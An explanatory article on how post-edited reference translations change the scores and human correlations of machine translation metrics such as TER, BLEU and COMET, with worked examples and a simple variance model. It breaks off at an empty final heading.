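# Post-edited references and the scores of automatic text metrics

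## How metrics use a reference, and three ways a post-edited one can arise

An automatic metric scores machine-written text by comparing it with a reference, a text that a human has approved as correct. Machine translation researchers have used such metrics for more than twenty years because human judges are slow and expensive, and the same metrics now score summaries, image captions and medical notes. A translator can write an independent reference from the source text, without seeing any machine's output. A translator can also post-edit, which means correcting a machine's output by hand until it is acceptable. Both methods can produce a good translation, but a metric may give the same output very different scores depending on the kind of reference.

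*A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) gives an example in which the machine's output reads "This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times." The independent reference reads "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times." The output is fluent and means the same thing, except that it lacks the word "American". A post-editor who fixed only that fault would produce a reference that differs from the output by one word.

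| Reference | TER (lower is better) | BLEU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times" | 31% | 32.3% |
| Corrected copy: "This week the Saudis denied information published in the American New York Times" | 7.7% | 76.8% |

The top row is from the paper, and the bottom row comes from applying the same formulas with the corrected copy as the reference, ignoring capitalization. Both rows score the same output, with the same single fault, but they differ in the amount of legitimate variation, meaning differences in wording between two correct texts. The corrected copy is a targeted reference, meaning that someone made it by post-editing the output being scored.

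### What the metrics count

TER, or translation edit rate, is the number of word edits needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the length of the reference in words. An edit can insert, delete or replace a single word, or move a run of words to another place. Each edit counts as one, no matter how far the words move.

In the Saudi example, the program moves "this week" from the front of the sentence to after "denied", replaces "the" with "Saudi" and "Saudis" with "Arabia", and inserts "American". That makes 4 edits over 13 words, or 31%. Only the last edit repairs a mistake. The other three count against the machine for phrasing that no reader would object to. Snover and colleagues concede that the score does not reflect how acceptable the sentence is, and that recognizing that the two sentences match would take human knowledge. When there are several references, TER counts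 the edits needed to match the closest one and divides by the average length of the references. With a targeted reference, the score is called HTER, for human-targeted translation edit rate.

BLEU works from the other direction and counts what the two texts share. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU* (2002), started from the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it comes to a professional human one. Their metric takes every run of one, two, three and four words in the output (an n-gram, for a run of n words) and asks what fraction also occurs in the reference. A reference word can match only once. Without that rule, an output consisting of "the" seven times over would score 7 out of 7 against "The cat is on the mat"; with it, the score is 2 out of 7. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four fractions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, since a very short output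 could otherwise score well by risking very little:

BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4), where BP = e^(1 − r/c) if the output's length c is at most the reference's length r, and 1 otherwise.

The Saudi output matches the independent reference on 10 of its 12 single words, 6 of 11 pairs, 3 of 10 triples and 1 of 9 runs of four. Multiplying the geometric mean of these fractions, 0.351, by the penalty for being one word short, 0.92, gives a score of 32.3%. Against the corrected copy, the fractions rise to 12 of 12, 10 of 11, 8 of 10 and 6 of 9. The missing "American" still lowers the score because it breaks every run that crosses the gap, but the phrasing of the rest no longer does.

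Other metrics compare characters instead of whole words. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. "Saudi" and "Saudis" are one character edit apart, whereas TER treats them as different words. The metric chrF compares runs of characters, by default up to six long. It therefore gives partial credit for a shared stem, which helps in languages where words change their endings a lot, but little or none for a synonym spelled differently. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) used chrF as a baseline alongside BLEU.

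All of these metrics measure surface form, the words and their order, as a stand-in for meaning. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how this can go wrong. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first repeats two of the reference's words in order, while the second, which has the right meaning, repeats only "cars".

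BERTScore is an embedding metric. A language model turns each word or piece of a word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. BERTScore pairs each word in the reference with the most similar word in the output and averages the similarities to get recall (R). It then pairs each word in the output with the most similar word in the reference to get precision (P), and combines the two as 2PR/(P + R). An output that uses "imported" can therefore earn credit when the reference uses "foreign". An exact copy of the reference still earns the top score, though, and a good paraphrase usually earns somewhat less.

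A trained metric learns to score translations from past human quality ratings. The best-known family is COMET. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, feed a multilingual language model three texts: the source, the machine's output and the reference. The model turns each text into one embedding. In the design that predicts a score directly, a smaller network takes the embeddings of the output and the reference, together with products and differences that compare the output with the reference and with the source. Training adjusts the system to bring its scores as close as possible to the human ratings.

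That network receives the source only through comparisons with the output, but it receives the reference's whole embedding. Rei and colleagues left out the raw source embedding after finding that it added almost nothing, and they reasoned that the most important information comes from the reference. A trained metric of this kind can therefore use the source as well as the reference, but its designers still expected it to rely on the reference.

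One version of COMET was trained to predict how much a human would correct a machine output. Its training data came from QT21, a collection of 173,000 entries that each hold a source sentence, a machine output, a human reference and a post-edited copy of the output. Rei and colleagues computed HTER from the output and its post-edited copy, then trained the network to predict that number from the source, the output and the human reference. The post-edited copy was not part of the network's input.

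### How researchers judge a metric

A metric is useful only if its scores rise and fall with readers' opinions of the texts. To test this, researchers collect human ratings for a set of outputs, run the metric on the same outputs, and compute how well the ratings and scores agree.

One kind of rating is direct assessment (DA), in which a person scores a single output from 0 to 100 by comparing it with either the source or a reference. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which runs contests for translation systems and metrics, used reference-based DA up to 2022. It now has professional translators compare outputs with the source, as *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) notes. A rater who cannot read the source has only the reference to go by, and may mark down a correct translation for being worded differently, as a word-counting metric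 does. If the metric and the rater both rely on the same reference, some of their agreement may come from the reference and not from the quality of the translation.

In newer methods, annotators look for errors. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), they mark each error and its severity, and a formula calculates the score. Lavie and colleagues give the usual weights as one point off for a minor error and five for a major one. In ESA (Error Span Annotation), annotators mark the faulty parts of the text and then set a slider between 0% and 100%, where 33% means "flawed" and 66% means "good".

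Two statistics are commonly used to measure how well a metric agrees with human judgments. Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely the metric's scores and the human scores follow a straight line. Kendall's tau considers only order. In the version that Rei and colleagues use, the data are pairs of translations of the same source, where people rated one translation as better. Tau is the number of pairs the metric orders correctly minus the number it orders incorrectly, divided by the total, with ties counted as incorrect. A metric that orders 70 out of 100 pairs correctly has a tau of 0.4, and random guessing gives a tau of about zero. WMT drops pairs whose DA scores differ by 25 points or less, which leaves only pairs where people saw a clear difference.

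What counts as one data point also matters a great deal. Segment-level correlation compares metric and human scores for each segment, typically a sentence or a paragraph. System-level correlation first averages each system's scores over the whole test set, so each system supplies one point. For WMT25, Lavie and colleagues had around 20 translation systems per language pair, so a system-level correlation can be based on about 20 points while a segment-level one is based on thousands.

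A metric can agree with human judgement over a whole test set and still misjudge single sentences, because averaging hides those mistakes. Papineni and colleagues acknowledged this with the example of a system that writes "East Asian economy" when every reference has "economy of East Asia". The system loses heavily on longer word sequences, although its wording is acceptable. They answered that BLEU has to match human judgement only over a whole test set. They argued that such penalties cancel out when systems are compared, because BLEU treats all systems alike and because several translators with different styles wrote the references.

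That argument assumes that bad luck affects every system about equally. If the references share their wording with one system in sentence after sentence, that system keeps gaining an advantage, and a bigger test set makes the wrong result look more certain.

### Three situations

Post-edited references turn up in three different situations, and it is easy to take evidence about one of them as evidence about another.

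**Every output has its own targeted reference.** Snover and colleagues set this up for HTER. An editor fluent in the target language sees the machine's output next to one or more existing references and changes the output until it is fluent and has the same meaning as the references. The edited version approximates the ideal reference, which is the one nearest to the output among all possible correct translations. Snover and colleagues coached their editors to make few changes, since an editor without that aim might paste in an existing reference. They also kept the length of the original references in the denominator, so that an editor could not lower the error rate by writing a long text.

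Comparing five systems takes five corrections per sentence, at 3 to 7 minutes each. This method favors no system, because it compares each output with a corrected version of itself. HTER agreed with human ratings better than plain TER did, but that agreement may come more from the editor than from the formula, since a person has already read the output and decided what is wrong with it before the score is calculated.

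**One system's post-edit serves as the reference for all of them.** This is much cheaper than post-editing every system's output. Suppose a translation agency has corrected output from the system it already uses and wants to know whether a rival would do better. The corrected texts are good translations, so the agency might grade both systems against them. They are targeted references for the agency's own system, but for the rival they are other-system post-edits, made by correcting another system's output.

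The Saudi sentence shows what can happen. Say the rival produces exactly what the human translator wrote, with "Saudi Arabia" at the front and "American" in its place. Against the corrected copy of the first system's output it needs three edits (one shift and two replacements), for a TER of 23%, and its BLEU is 62.6%. The first system, which left out a word, has a TER of 7.7% and a BLEU of 76.8%. Both metrics put the sentence with a mistake above the sentence without one. (Against the independent reference the rival would get a perfect score, which is luck of another sort.)

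One sentence is weak evidence about a test set of a thousand. It doesn't show how large the bias toward the post-edited system is on average, whether that bias can reverse a ranking, or whether it also affects metrics such as BERTScore and COMET, which were designed to depend less on exact wording. A system whose phrasing happens to resemble the post-edited system's should also gain, even though nobody corrected its output.

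**A reference thought to be independent turns out to be post-edited.** Organisers can ask for independent references and still not get them. Lavie and colleagues report that the translators who supplied WMT25's references were told to work "from scratch", but a translator short of time can run the source through an online system and edit the output. The finished text isn't marked as post-edited, and researchers have since found such references in published test sets. The effect on scores is the same as when organisers knowingly use a post-edit of one system's output as the reference for every system, except that nobody knows to look for it, which system has the advantage, or whether it affects the whole test set or only part of it. This case therefore also raises the questions of how to recognise a post-edited reference from the text alone and which past comparisons such references may have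 distorted.

WMT has since stopped trying to keep post-editing out of its references. In its plans for the 2026 translation contest, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to post-edit machine output when making references, and said that many language pairs would have no human reference. According to the task description for the accompanying metrics contest (WMT, 2026), the test file marks each reference as "human", "postedit" or "pseudo", where "pseudo" means machine-generated. These labels disclose post-editing, but the published format has no field for the name of the system whose output the translator corrected, so a user can see that some system may have an advantage but not which one.

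## Why editing the output changes what the score measures

Only one of the four edits that TER counted in the Saudi sentence repaired a mistake, and the rest were legitimate variation. Any distance between an output and a reference splits in the same way:

D = E + V

D is the distance the metric reports, E is the part due to real errors, and V is the part due to legitimate variation. For the Saudi sentence, E is 1/13 and V is 3/13 when the output is scored against the independent reference. Against the corrected copy, E is still 1/13 but V is zero.

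E and V can be defined without labelling individual edits, using a hypothetical list of every acceptable translation of a sentence. E is the distance from the output to the nearest text on the list, and V is the extra distance when the metric uses a different text from the list as its reference. V can't be negative, because E is already the smallest distance to any text on the list. These definitions suit TER well, since it measures distance by counting edits. They fit BLEU more loosely, because one wrong word can break up to ten n-grams, but the same reasoning applies if distance is defined as the shortfall from a perfect score.

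A metric measures only D, so a TER of 31% could belong to a bad sentence that happens to share the reference's phrasing or to a nearly perfect one that is worded differently.

Czech translations of one English headline show how large V can get. Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, scored one system's translation of "Three Scottish students named among Europe's best" against 13 references, all of them good. One of the 13 matches the output word for word, so E is zero, and every point the output loses against the other 12 is V. Its BLEU score ranged from 10 to 100 depending on the reference. The 10 came from the best human translation, which restructures the sentence. COMET scores ranged from 78 to 131 (the scale of that version goes past 100). The restructured reference gave the 78, and the other 12 gave scores between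 114 and 131.

### How variation weakens the correlation

Let Q be the quality that human raters assign to each sentence. Suppose for now that V is unrelated to both E and Q. That seems plausible, since a translator's choice between "Saudi Arabia" and "the Saudis" has little to do with how many mistakes the machine made. Pearson's correlation between D and Q is their covariance, which measures how far they move together, divided by the product of their standard deviations:

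r(D,Q) = Cov(D,Q) / (sd(D) × sd(Q))

Because D is E plus V, Cov(D,Q) equals Cov(E,Q) + Cov(V,Q), and Cov(V,Q) is zero if V is unrelated to Q. Variation therefore adds nothing to the top of the fraction, but it does add to the bottom. The variance of a sum of two unrelated quantities is the sum of their variances, so sd(D) is the square root of Var E + Var V. Substituting both results and rearranging gives:

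r(D,Q) = r(E,Q) × sqrt(Var E / (Var E + Var V))

Here r(E,Q) is the correlation the metric would have if it counted only real errors. It is negative because more errors mean lower quality, but the sign doesn't matter below. The square root is a factor between 0 and 1 that weakens this correlation.

| Var V compared with Var E | Discount | Correlation if r(E,Q) is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.00 | 0.80 |
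| One third | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Equal | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 3 times | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 8 times | 0.33 | 0.27 |

When Var V is three times Var E, the discount is the square root of 1/4, so the correlation halves. This happens if, from one sentence to the next, E typically differs from its average by 10 points and V by only about 17.

V lowers the correlation because it varies from sentence to sentence, and its average level doesn't matter. If V were exactly 0.25 for every sentence, all the scores would shift by the same amount and the correlation would stay the same. But V might be 0.05 for a sentence where the translator happened to pick the machine's phrasing and 0.50 for the next one. A targeted reference brings V close to zero for every sentence, so V varies little and the correlation rises towards r(E,Q).

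Even with a perfect targeted reference, the correlation between TER and human quality ratings can't exceed r(E,Q), the correlation between the number of edits and quality, which is less than 1. TER counts a missing comma and a missing "not" as one edit each, while a human rater would treat them very differently.

### One post-edit for two systems

Papineni and colleagues expected penalties for harmless wording to cancel out over a test set, and in the model they do when the reference is independent. If V has a standard deviation of 0.15 per sentence, its contribution to a system's average varies by about 0.015 over 100 sentences and by less than 0.005 over 1,000, so V mostly harms the scoring of single sentences.

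V doesn't cancel if the reference is a post-edit of one system's output. Suppose the true error rate is 0.30 for system A and 0.20 for system B, and V averages 0.25 for any system whose output wasn't used to make the reference.

| Reference | A's score | B's score | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reference | 0.55 | 0.45 | B |
| A's post-edit, used for both | 0.30 | 0.45 | A |
| B's post-edit, used for both | 0.55 | 0.20 | B |
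| A separate targeted reference for each | 0.30 | 0.20 | B |

B makes a third fewer errors than A but still scores worse when A's post-edit is the reference. To score better, B would need a true error rate below 0.05, one sixth of A's. In general, using A's post-edit reverses the true order whenever B's lead in real errors is smaller than B's V. Using B's post-edit gives the right order but widens the gap from 0.10 to 0.35, so a customer reading those scores would think B was far better than A.

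A third system can benefit too. If system C uses phrasing similar to A's, its V against A's post-edit might be only 0.05. With a true error rate of 0.28, C would score 0.33 and rank above B, even though B makes fewer mistakes.

This can happen even when only some of the references are post-edited. If a share f of the references are post-edits of A's output and the rest are independent, A's average is 0.55 − 0.25f and B's stays at 0.45, so A takes the lead once f passes 40%. These numbers are invented, and experiments are needed to find out how often real systems change places. But the outcome depends on the size of V relative to the true gap, so closely matched systems are the most likely to change places.

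### The closest acceptable text

In the model's terms, a targeted reference is an attempt to measure E directly. An Arabic sentence used by Snover and colleagues shows how an editor finds the closest acceptable text. Two independent references ended with "the conditions of the bodies" and "the state of the bodies". The machine had written "the situation of the matter is linked to the dead bodies". The editor kept "linked to" and "dead bodies", which is a correct translation although neither reference uses it. The finished text reads "the matter is linked to the condition of the dead bodies", so only the edits that fix the garbled part are counted.

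Snover and colleagues tried this on 100 sentences from two systems. TER averaged 57.0% with one independent reference, 49.6% with four, and 33.5% with a targeted reference. If the targeted figure is a fair estimate of E, then V was about 23 points with one reference, and adding three more references removed only about 7 of those points. Among the edit types, substitutions fell the most between four references and a targeted one, from 25.8 to 14.6 points. Snover and colleagues presume this happened because editors often accepted the machine's word as a synonym.

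Editing brings a reference closer to a system's output only if the editor starts from that output. Zouhar and Bojar had people post-edit human references instead, and BLEU scores for one commercial set of references fell from 37.1 to 31.0. Agreement with human ratings rose slightly in most cases. Professional editing raised the average Kendall's tau by 0.025 for the weakest set of references and by 0.002 for a set by translation scholars, presumably by fixing faults in the references.

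A post-editor finds the nearest acceptable text for one output at a time. Annotators can instead write down all the acceptable texts in advance and have a computer search for the nearest one. Dreyer and Marcu (2012) argued in *HyTER* that metrics such as BLEU and TER compute sensible distances and fail only because they have too few references. Their annotators built translations phrase by phrase. For a Spanish phrase meaning "the Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi", an annotator lists "prime minister", "PM", "premier" and "head of government" on one card, then reuses that card inside a longer one that allows both "the Italian premier" and "the premier of Italy". Every path through the network of cards is a complete English sentence.

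The networks grow quickly because the choices multiply. Dreyer and Marcu's networks covered 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words. After two to two and a half hours of work on each sentence, one annotator's network held a median of 1.5 million translations for Arabic and 5.2 million for Chinese. Merging several annotators' networks, so that one person's phrases could combine with another's, raised the medians above 200 billion and 800 billion.

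The HyTER metric finds the path through the network that needs the fewest edits and divides the number of edits by the path's length. Any acceptable translation in the network scores zero, however it is worded. HyTER is in effect an automatic estimate of E. It ranked five Chinese-to-English systems in the same order as HTER and human raters did, while BLEU and two other automatic metrics did not.

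Dreyer and Marcu measured how well each metric agreed with HTER on texts of different lengths. For single sentences, BLEU with one reference correlated with HTER at 0.51 for Arabic and 0.46 for Chinese, and HyTER at 0.64 and 0.71. BLEU with four references did better than HyTER on Arabic, at 0.68, but worse on Chinese, at 0.61. For texts of 64 sentences, every automatic metric correlated with HTER at between 0.95 and 0.98. This convergence would be expected if V is mostly noise that averages out, but part of it comes from the design. All the 64-sentence texts were random draws from the same 82 sentences, so any two of them shared most of their material.

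Dreyer and Marcu compared independent human references with the networks, which contain billions of translations, and found that the average distance to the nearest path was still 19% for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of the edits needed to match that path involved optional small words such as "the" and "of", obvious swaps such as "this" for "that", or spelling. Some of the rest may reflect real mistakes by the human translators, but a professional can clearly write a sentence that no annotator thought of.

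### Fifty sentences in Czech

This is harder in Czech, because changing the verb may change the grammatical case of its object, and with it the endings of the noun and its adjectives. Bojar, Macháček and colleagues (2013), in *Scratching the Surface of Possible Translations*, built a tool that let translators attach such conditions to each phrase. Six translators worked on 50 sentences from WMT's 2011 test set for up to two hours each. Those who typed their phrases in the programming language Prolog averaged 255,000 references per sentence, and those who used a web page averaged 49,000. For the 25 sentences that two people handled, the two sets had only 4.4% of their translations in common.

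Bojar and colleagues then asked how well BLEU agreed with WMT's human ranking of the competing systems when they changed the references:

| References | Sentences | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| One official reference | 50 | 0.47 |
| Four independent references | 50 | 0.65 |
| Two post-edits | 50 | 0.70 |
| One post-edit | 50 | 0.72 |
| Up to 50,000 enumerated translations | 50 | 0.78 |
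| One official reference | 3,003 | 0.69 |
| Four independent references | 3,003 | about 0.74 |

Fifty post-edited sentences did as well as 3,003 independent translations, which Bojar and colleagues called surprising. With only 14 systems to rank, the difference between 0.69 and 0.72 means very little, but the jump from 0.47 on the same 50 sentences is harder to dismiss, and it fits the model. Independent references leave a lot of output unscored. Bojar and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about a third of the words in a system's output had no match in the reference even though they contained no error. Translating more sentences averages out this noise, and post-editing prevents much of it.

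These were other-system post-edits, however. Editors had corrected the output of a single system, similar to those in the contest, so the model predicts a tilt towards systems with similar phrasing. The string similarities that Bojar and colleagues report, on a scale where 1 means identical, show a small tilt. Online-B, an anonymous commercial system, had a similarity of 0.55 to the official reference, and cu-tamchyna, a system from Charles University, had 0.52. The order switched against the first editor's version, where online-B had 0.66 and cu-tamchyna had 0.68. Both had 0.65 against the enumerated translations, which were not derived from either system.

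Bojar and colleagues suggested that developers post-edit 50 sentences from a baseline system and use them to judge later modifications of it. Under the model, that advice holds as long as the modified system keeps roughly the baseline's phrasing. A modification that made the system more fluent by rewording its sentences would be penalized in V for the new wording.

### Where the assumptions break down

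The model assumes that a post-editor fixes every real error and changes nothing else. Real editors miss some errors. A missed error stays in the reference, where it matches the output and counts as correct, so E comes out too low. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had two groups edit French machine translations of English research abstracts on language processing. One group consisted of specialists in that field, and the other of translators and linguists. Minder et al. then marked errors by hand in the 24 abstracts that both groups edited. The specialists left 68 of 353 errors untouched (19%), and the mixed group left 131 of 358 (37%). The specialists also introduced 33 new errors, and the mixed group introduced 26.

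The editors Snover and colleagues hired also tended to err in the machine output's favour. Other editors checked every targeted reference without seeing the output and changed 0.63 words per sentence on average, mostly to fix small slips in things like verb agreement. Their changes raised the average HTER.

Editors may miss more errors as machine text gets better. *Beyond Human-Only*, a 2024 study of human and machine post-editing, found that post-editing reduces errors but does not eliminate them, and that people changed human translations less than machine ones. The study suggests that this may be because unfamiliar patterns make errors stand out, while errors in natural-looking text are easier to overlook. If so, a system that writes smoothly would lose fewer points for its mistakes than it should.

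Editors also change text that was already fine, which puts some V back into the score. Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, gave five translation students a Finnish machine translation of a short English news text and told them to reuse as much of it as possible. Even so, 34% of the edits were unnecessary, often changes in word order or deleted pronouns. They cite an earlier study by de Almeida (2013), in which 16% to 25% of changes were a matter of preference and editors missed 11% to 15% of the essential ones. In the abstracts that Minder and colleagues annotated, about a quarter of the specialists' changes and a sixth of the translators' replaced one correct wording with another.

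Missed errors lower HTER and optional changes raise it, so the two faults can hide each other. If an output has a true error rate of 0.30 and the editor misses a fifth of the errors, the necessary corrections come to 0.24. If a quarter of all the editor's changes are optional, the measured HTER is 0.32. The average is close to the true rate, but the missed errors and optional changes fall on different sentences, so the scores of single sentences are still noisy.

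How much of this gets into the score depends on the instructions and on the editor. The editors Snover and colleagues hired produced much higher HTER scores without coaching, and even with coaching the four editors' averages ranged from 29.9% to 36.4%. The editors working for Minder and colleagues, who had to make the text fit for a journal, differed by more. eTranslation's output had an HTER of 24.4% when the specialists edited it and 10.6% when the translators did, though the two groups worked on partly different abstracts.

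One remedy is to use several editors and look for agreement. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had three professionals correct the same translations. They counted a passage that all three changed as a major error and a passage that two changed as a minor one, reasoning that editors agree more about serious mistakes. They didn't count a change that only one editor made as an error. An ordinary targeted reference comes from one editor, so its changes can't be sorted this way.

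The assumption that V is unrelated to quality is the shakiest. If better systems tend to choose the words a professional would choose, V falls as quality rises, so D tracks quality better than the formula predicts and an independent reference does less harm. But V can also rise with quality, because a good translator who avoids copying the structure of the source produces a text that is further from everyone else's. Zouhar and Bojar found that references by translation scholars, the best by human judgement, worked slightly worse for the metrics than ordinary professional ones, because the scholars restructured more sentences. If a fluent system does the same, an excellent sentence with an E of 0.05 and a V of 0.30 gets a D of 0.35, while a clumsy, literal one with an E of 0.20 and a V of 0.12 gets 0.32 and is ranked higher.

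Editors' mistakes also depend on the quality of the output they edit. In *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016) had professionals edit English-to-Spanish output from several systems. The system with the lowest BLEU score needed the most editing and still ended up with the worst finished text. The translators in the study by Minder and colleagues showed the same pattern, but the specialists did not. When editors miss more errors in bad output, targeted references make weak systems look better than they are. Suppose system A has a true error rate of 0.30 and system B has one of 0.20. If editors miss 30% of A's errors and 10% of B's, the measured rates are 0.21 and 0.18. B still ranks ahead of A, but the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.03.

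### A metric that responded to meaning alone

Some metrics presumably penalise variation less than TER does. A weight w can represent this:

D = E + wV

For TER, w is 1. For a metric that responded only to meaning, w would be 0, and under the model the 13 references for the Scottish headline would all give the same score. Replacing an independent reference with a targeted one wouldn't raise the metric's correlation with human ratings, since there would be no V to remove. A and B would score 0.30 and 0.20 no matter whose output the editor had corrected. If a metric's scores or correlations change when researchers swap one kind of correct reference for another, the size of the change indicates how much the metric depends on surface form.

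A metric between the two extremes can agree well with human ratings and still favour the system whose output the editor corrected. For example, if Var V is three times Var E, the correlation of a metric with a w of 0.5 recovers from 50% to 76% of the maximum. But with A's post-edit as the reference, B scores 0.20 + 0.125 = 0.325, which is still worse than A's 0.30. With these numbers, the order is right only if w is below 0.4.

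Even with a w of 0, errors the editor misses can favor A. If the editor misses a fifth of A's errors, those errors become part of the reference, and A's score drops to 0.24. B got those passages right, so its meaning there now differs from the reference's, and its score rises to as much as 0.26. A wins again, even though the metric compares meaning perfectly. Fixing this takes a more careful editor or a metric that also checks the source text.

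## Correlation with human judgement in machine translation

Snover and colleagues introduced HTER and tested how well it agrees with human ratings. They took 100 sentences from a 2004 Arabic-to-English contest, each translated by two anonymous systems, one of the weaker entrants and one of the best. Two judges had rated all 200 translations for fluency and adequacy (how much of the meaning survives). Four native English speakers who knew no Arabic then wrote two targeted references for each translation, with the coaching and second check described earlier.

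Each sentence also had four independent translations, so the same outputs could be scored in several ways. Besides TER and BLEU, Snover and colleagues tested METEOR, which pairs identical words, then pairs leftover words that share a stem (such as "condition" and "conditions"), and lowers the score when the pairs come in a different order. The table gives absolute Pearson correlations with the average human rating.

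| Metric | One independent reference | Four independent references | One targeted reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TER | 0.390 | 0.539 | 0.630 |
| BLEU | 0.325 | 0.391 | 0.579 |
| METEOR | 0.493 | 0.550 | 0.602 |

One targeted reference beat four independent ones for every metric. The gain was 0.188 for BLEU, 0.091 for TER and only 0.052 for METEOR. The model would predict METEOR's smaller gain if that metric depends less on surface form. Its stem matching already accepts some legitimate variation, which leaves less for a targeted reference to remove.

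With one independent reference, METEOR's correlation with human judgement is 0.168 higher than BLEU's. With a targeted reference, the correlations of all three metrics are within 0.051 of each other, and METEOR no longer leads. Most of the difference between the metrics seems to come from how heavily they penalize acceptable wording rather than from how they count real errors. The order of the three targeted scores is uncertain, though, because a correlation of about 0.6 measured on 200 outputs has a standard error of roughly 0.045.

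HTER also correlated better with the judges' average rating (0.630) than the two judges did with each other (0.478). Snover and colleagues concluded that people who judge translations should write a new reference and count errors instead of giving subjective scores. But a correlation of 0.478 mostly shows how noisy the judges' scores were. If each judge's score is the output's real quality plus an independent error of the same typical size, a perfect measure of quality would correlate at √0.478, or 0.69, with one judge and at about 0.80 with the average of two. HTER's correlations with the individual judges were 0.506 and 0.575, which are higher than the judges' correlation with each other but well below 0.69.

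The same data can test the model from the previous section. If a targeted reference removes all legitimate variation, the discount factor in that model should equal the correlation between the metric's scores with an independent reference and its scores with a targeted one. TER with one independent reference correlated with HTER at 0.606. Multiplying this by HTER's correlation with the raters, 0.630, predicts a correlation of 0.38 between TER and the raters.

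| Metric and references | Correlation with the targeted version | Predicted correlation with raters | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TER, one | 0.606 | 0.38 | 0.390 |
| TER, four | 0.789 | 0.50 | 0.539 |
| BLEU, one | 0.535 | 0.31 | 0.325 |
| BLEU, four | 0.687 | 0.40 | 0.391 |
| METEOR, one | 0.744 | 0.45 | 0.493 |
| METEOR, four | 0.806 | 0.49 | 0.550 |

The predictions for BLEU and for TER with one reference are off by no more than 0.015, which is good for such a crude model. The other three are 0.04 to 0.07 too low, so in those cases the independent references contained some information about quality that the targeted reference didn't. Better outputs may tend to use the words a professional would, and the targeted references may contain small mistakes that four professional translations don't.

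### HTER becomes a standard

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had already chosen post-edit distance (HTER) as the measure for its GALE translation program, partly because earlier studies had shown what edit rate corresponds to text that military personnel can use directly. NIST, the US standards institute, ran the evaluations and tested the method beforehand. In that trial, Przybocki, Sanders and Le, in *Edit Distance*, had volunteers correct translations of Chinese news stories by two strong systems and compared the edit counts with careful human judgments of adequacy. Averaged across editors, edit distance correlated with those judgments at 0.831, METEOR at 0.789 and BLEU at 0.764, but only edit distance relied on a human editor.

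In an earlier trial on Arabic, five volunteers corrected the same ten documents from three systems. Their edit rates ranged from 25.1% to 27.9% for the best system and from 41.4% to 50.7% for the worst. Bad output can be repaired in many ways, and some editors find shorter repairs than others, so HTER is least repeatable on the worst output.

HTER later spread to quality estimation, the task of predicting how good a translation is without any reference. For years, WMT's yearly contest in quality estimation ranked entries by how well they predicted HTER. Researchers also trained metrics on HTER, as Rei and colleagues did with one version of COMET.

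### Nine language pairs

By 2016, much research relied on an experiment with 200 outputs in one language pair. *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2016) repeated it with outputs from 131 systems that had entered WMT's 2013 contest, in nine language pairs. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared each output with an independent reference and rated from 0 to 100 how well it expressed the meaning. Graham and colleagues included deliberately damaged translations and discarded the ratings of anyone who didn't reliably score them lower. This left between 15 and 80 ratings per output, which they adjusted for each worker's scoring habits and averaged.

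Volunteers who didn't know the purpose of the study wrote the targeted references. They saw the output and the independent reference, and had to make the output grammatical and give it the same meaning as the reference with as few changes as possible. Nobody coached them on how TER counts edits.

| Language pair | TER | HTER | BLEU | HBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 0.230 | 0.607 | 0.153 | 0.612 |
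| German to English | 0.480 | 0.779 | 0.429 | 0.845 |
| Spanish to English | 0.389 | 0.669 | 0.433 | 0.664 |
| French to English | 0.508 | 0.674 | 0.389 | 0.740 |
| Russian to English | 0.041 | 0.589 | 0.040 | 0.588 |
| English to German | 0.247 | 0.543 | 0.475 | 0.582 |
| English to Spanish | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.411 | 0.710 |
| English to French | 0.271 | 0.654 | 0.372 | 0.637 |
| English to Russian | 0.421 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.573 |

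With targeted references, the average correlation with human judgement across the nine language pairs rises from 0.32 to 0.64 for TER and from 0.36 to 0.66 for BLEU. The correlation improves in every pair, although the gain for BLEU in English to Russian is tiny.

HTER's advantage over HBLEU disappeared. HBLEU had a significantly higher correlation for German to English and French to English, and the difference wasn't significant in the other seven pairs. Graham and colleagues also tried three other edit-based formulas, and HTER was not the best of the five in any pair. For Czech to English, the best was a formula that ignores word order. Once the reference is targeted, the choice of formula seems to matter much less than the editing.

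The German-to-English figures fit the model well. Dividing TER's 0.480 by HTER's 0.779 gives a factor of 0.62, so the variance of V is about 1.6 times the variance of E, the same ratio as in the Arabic experiment. For Russian to English, the factor is 0.041 / 0.589, or 0.07, and V would need 205 times the variance of E. If E had a standard deviation of 0.2 edits per word, V's would have to be nearly 3, but the whole TER score seldom exceeds 1.

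Part of the problem is that Graham and colleagues had only 70 outputs for Russian to English, so a measured correlation of 0.041 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.20 to 0.27. At 0.27 the variance ratio drops below 4, which is believable. The formula also treats HTER as if it were E, but HTER is affected by errors the editors missed and changes they didn't need to make. Finally, the formula assumes that V is unrelated to the ratings, which may be false here because the raters read the same independent reference that TER used. If an unusual wording made both TER and the raters score an output worse, TER's correlation would go up and the formula would underestimate V.

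### What HTER gets wrong

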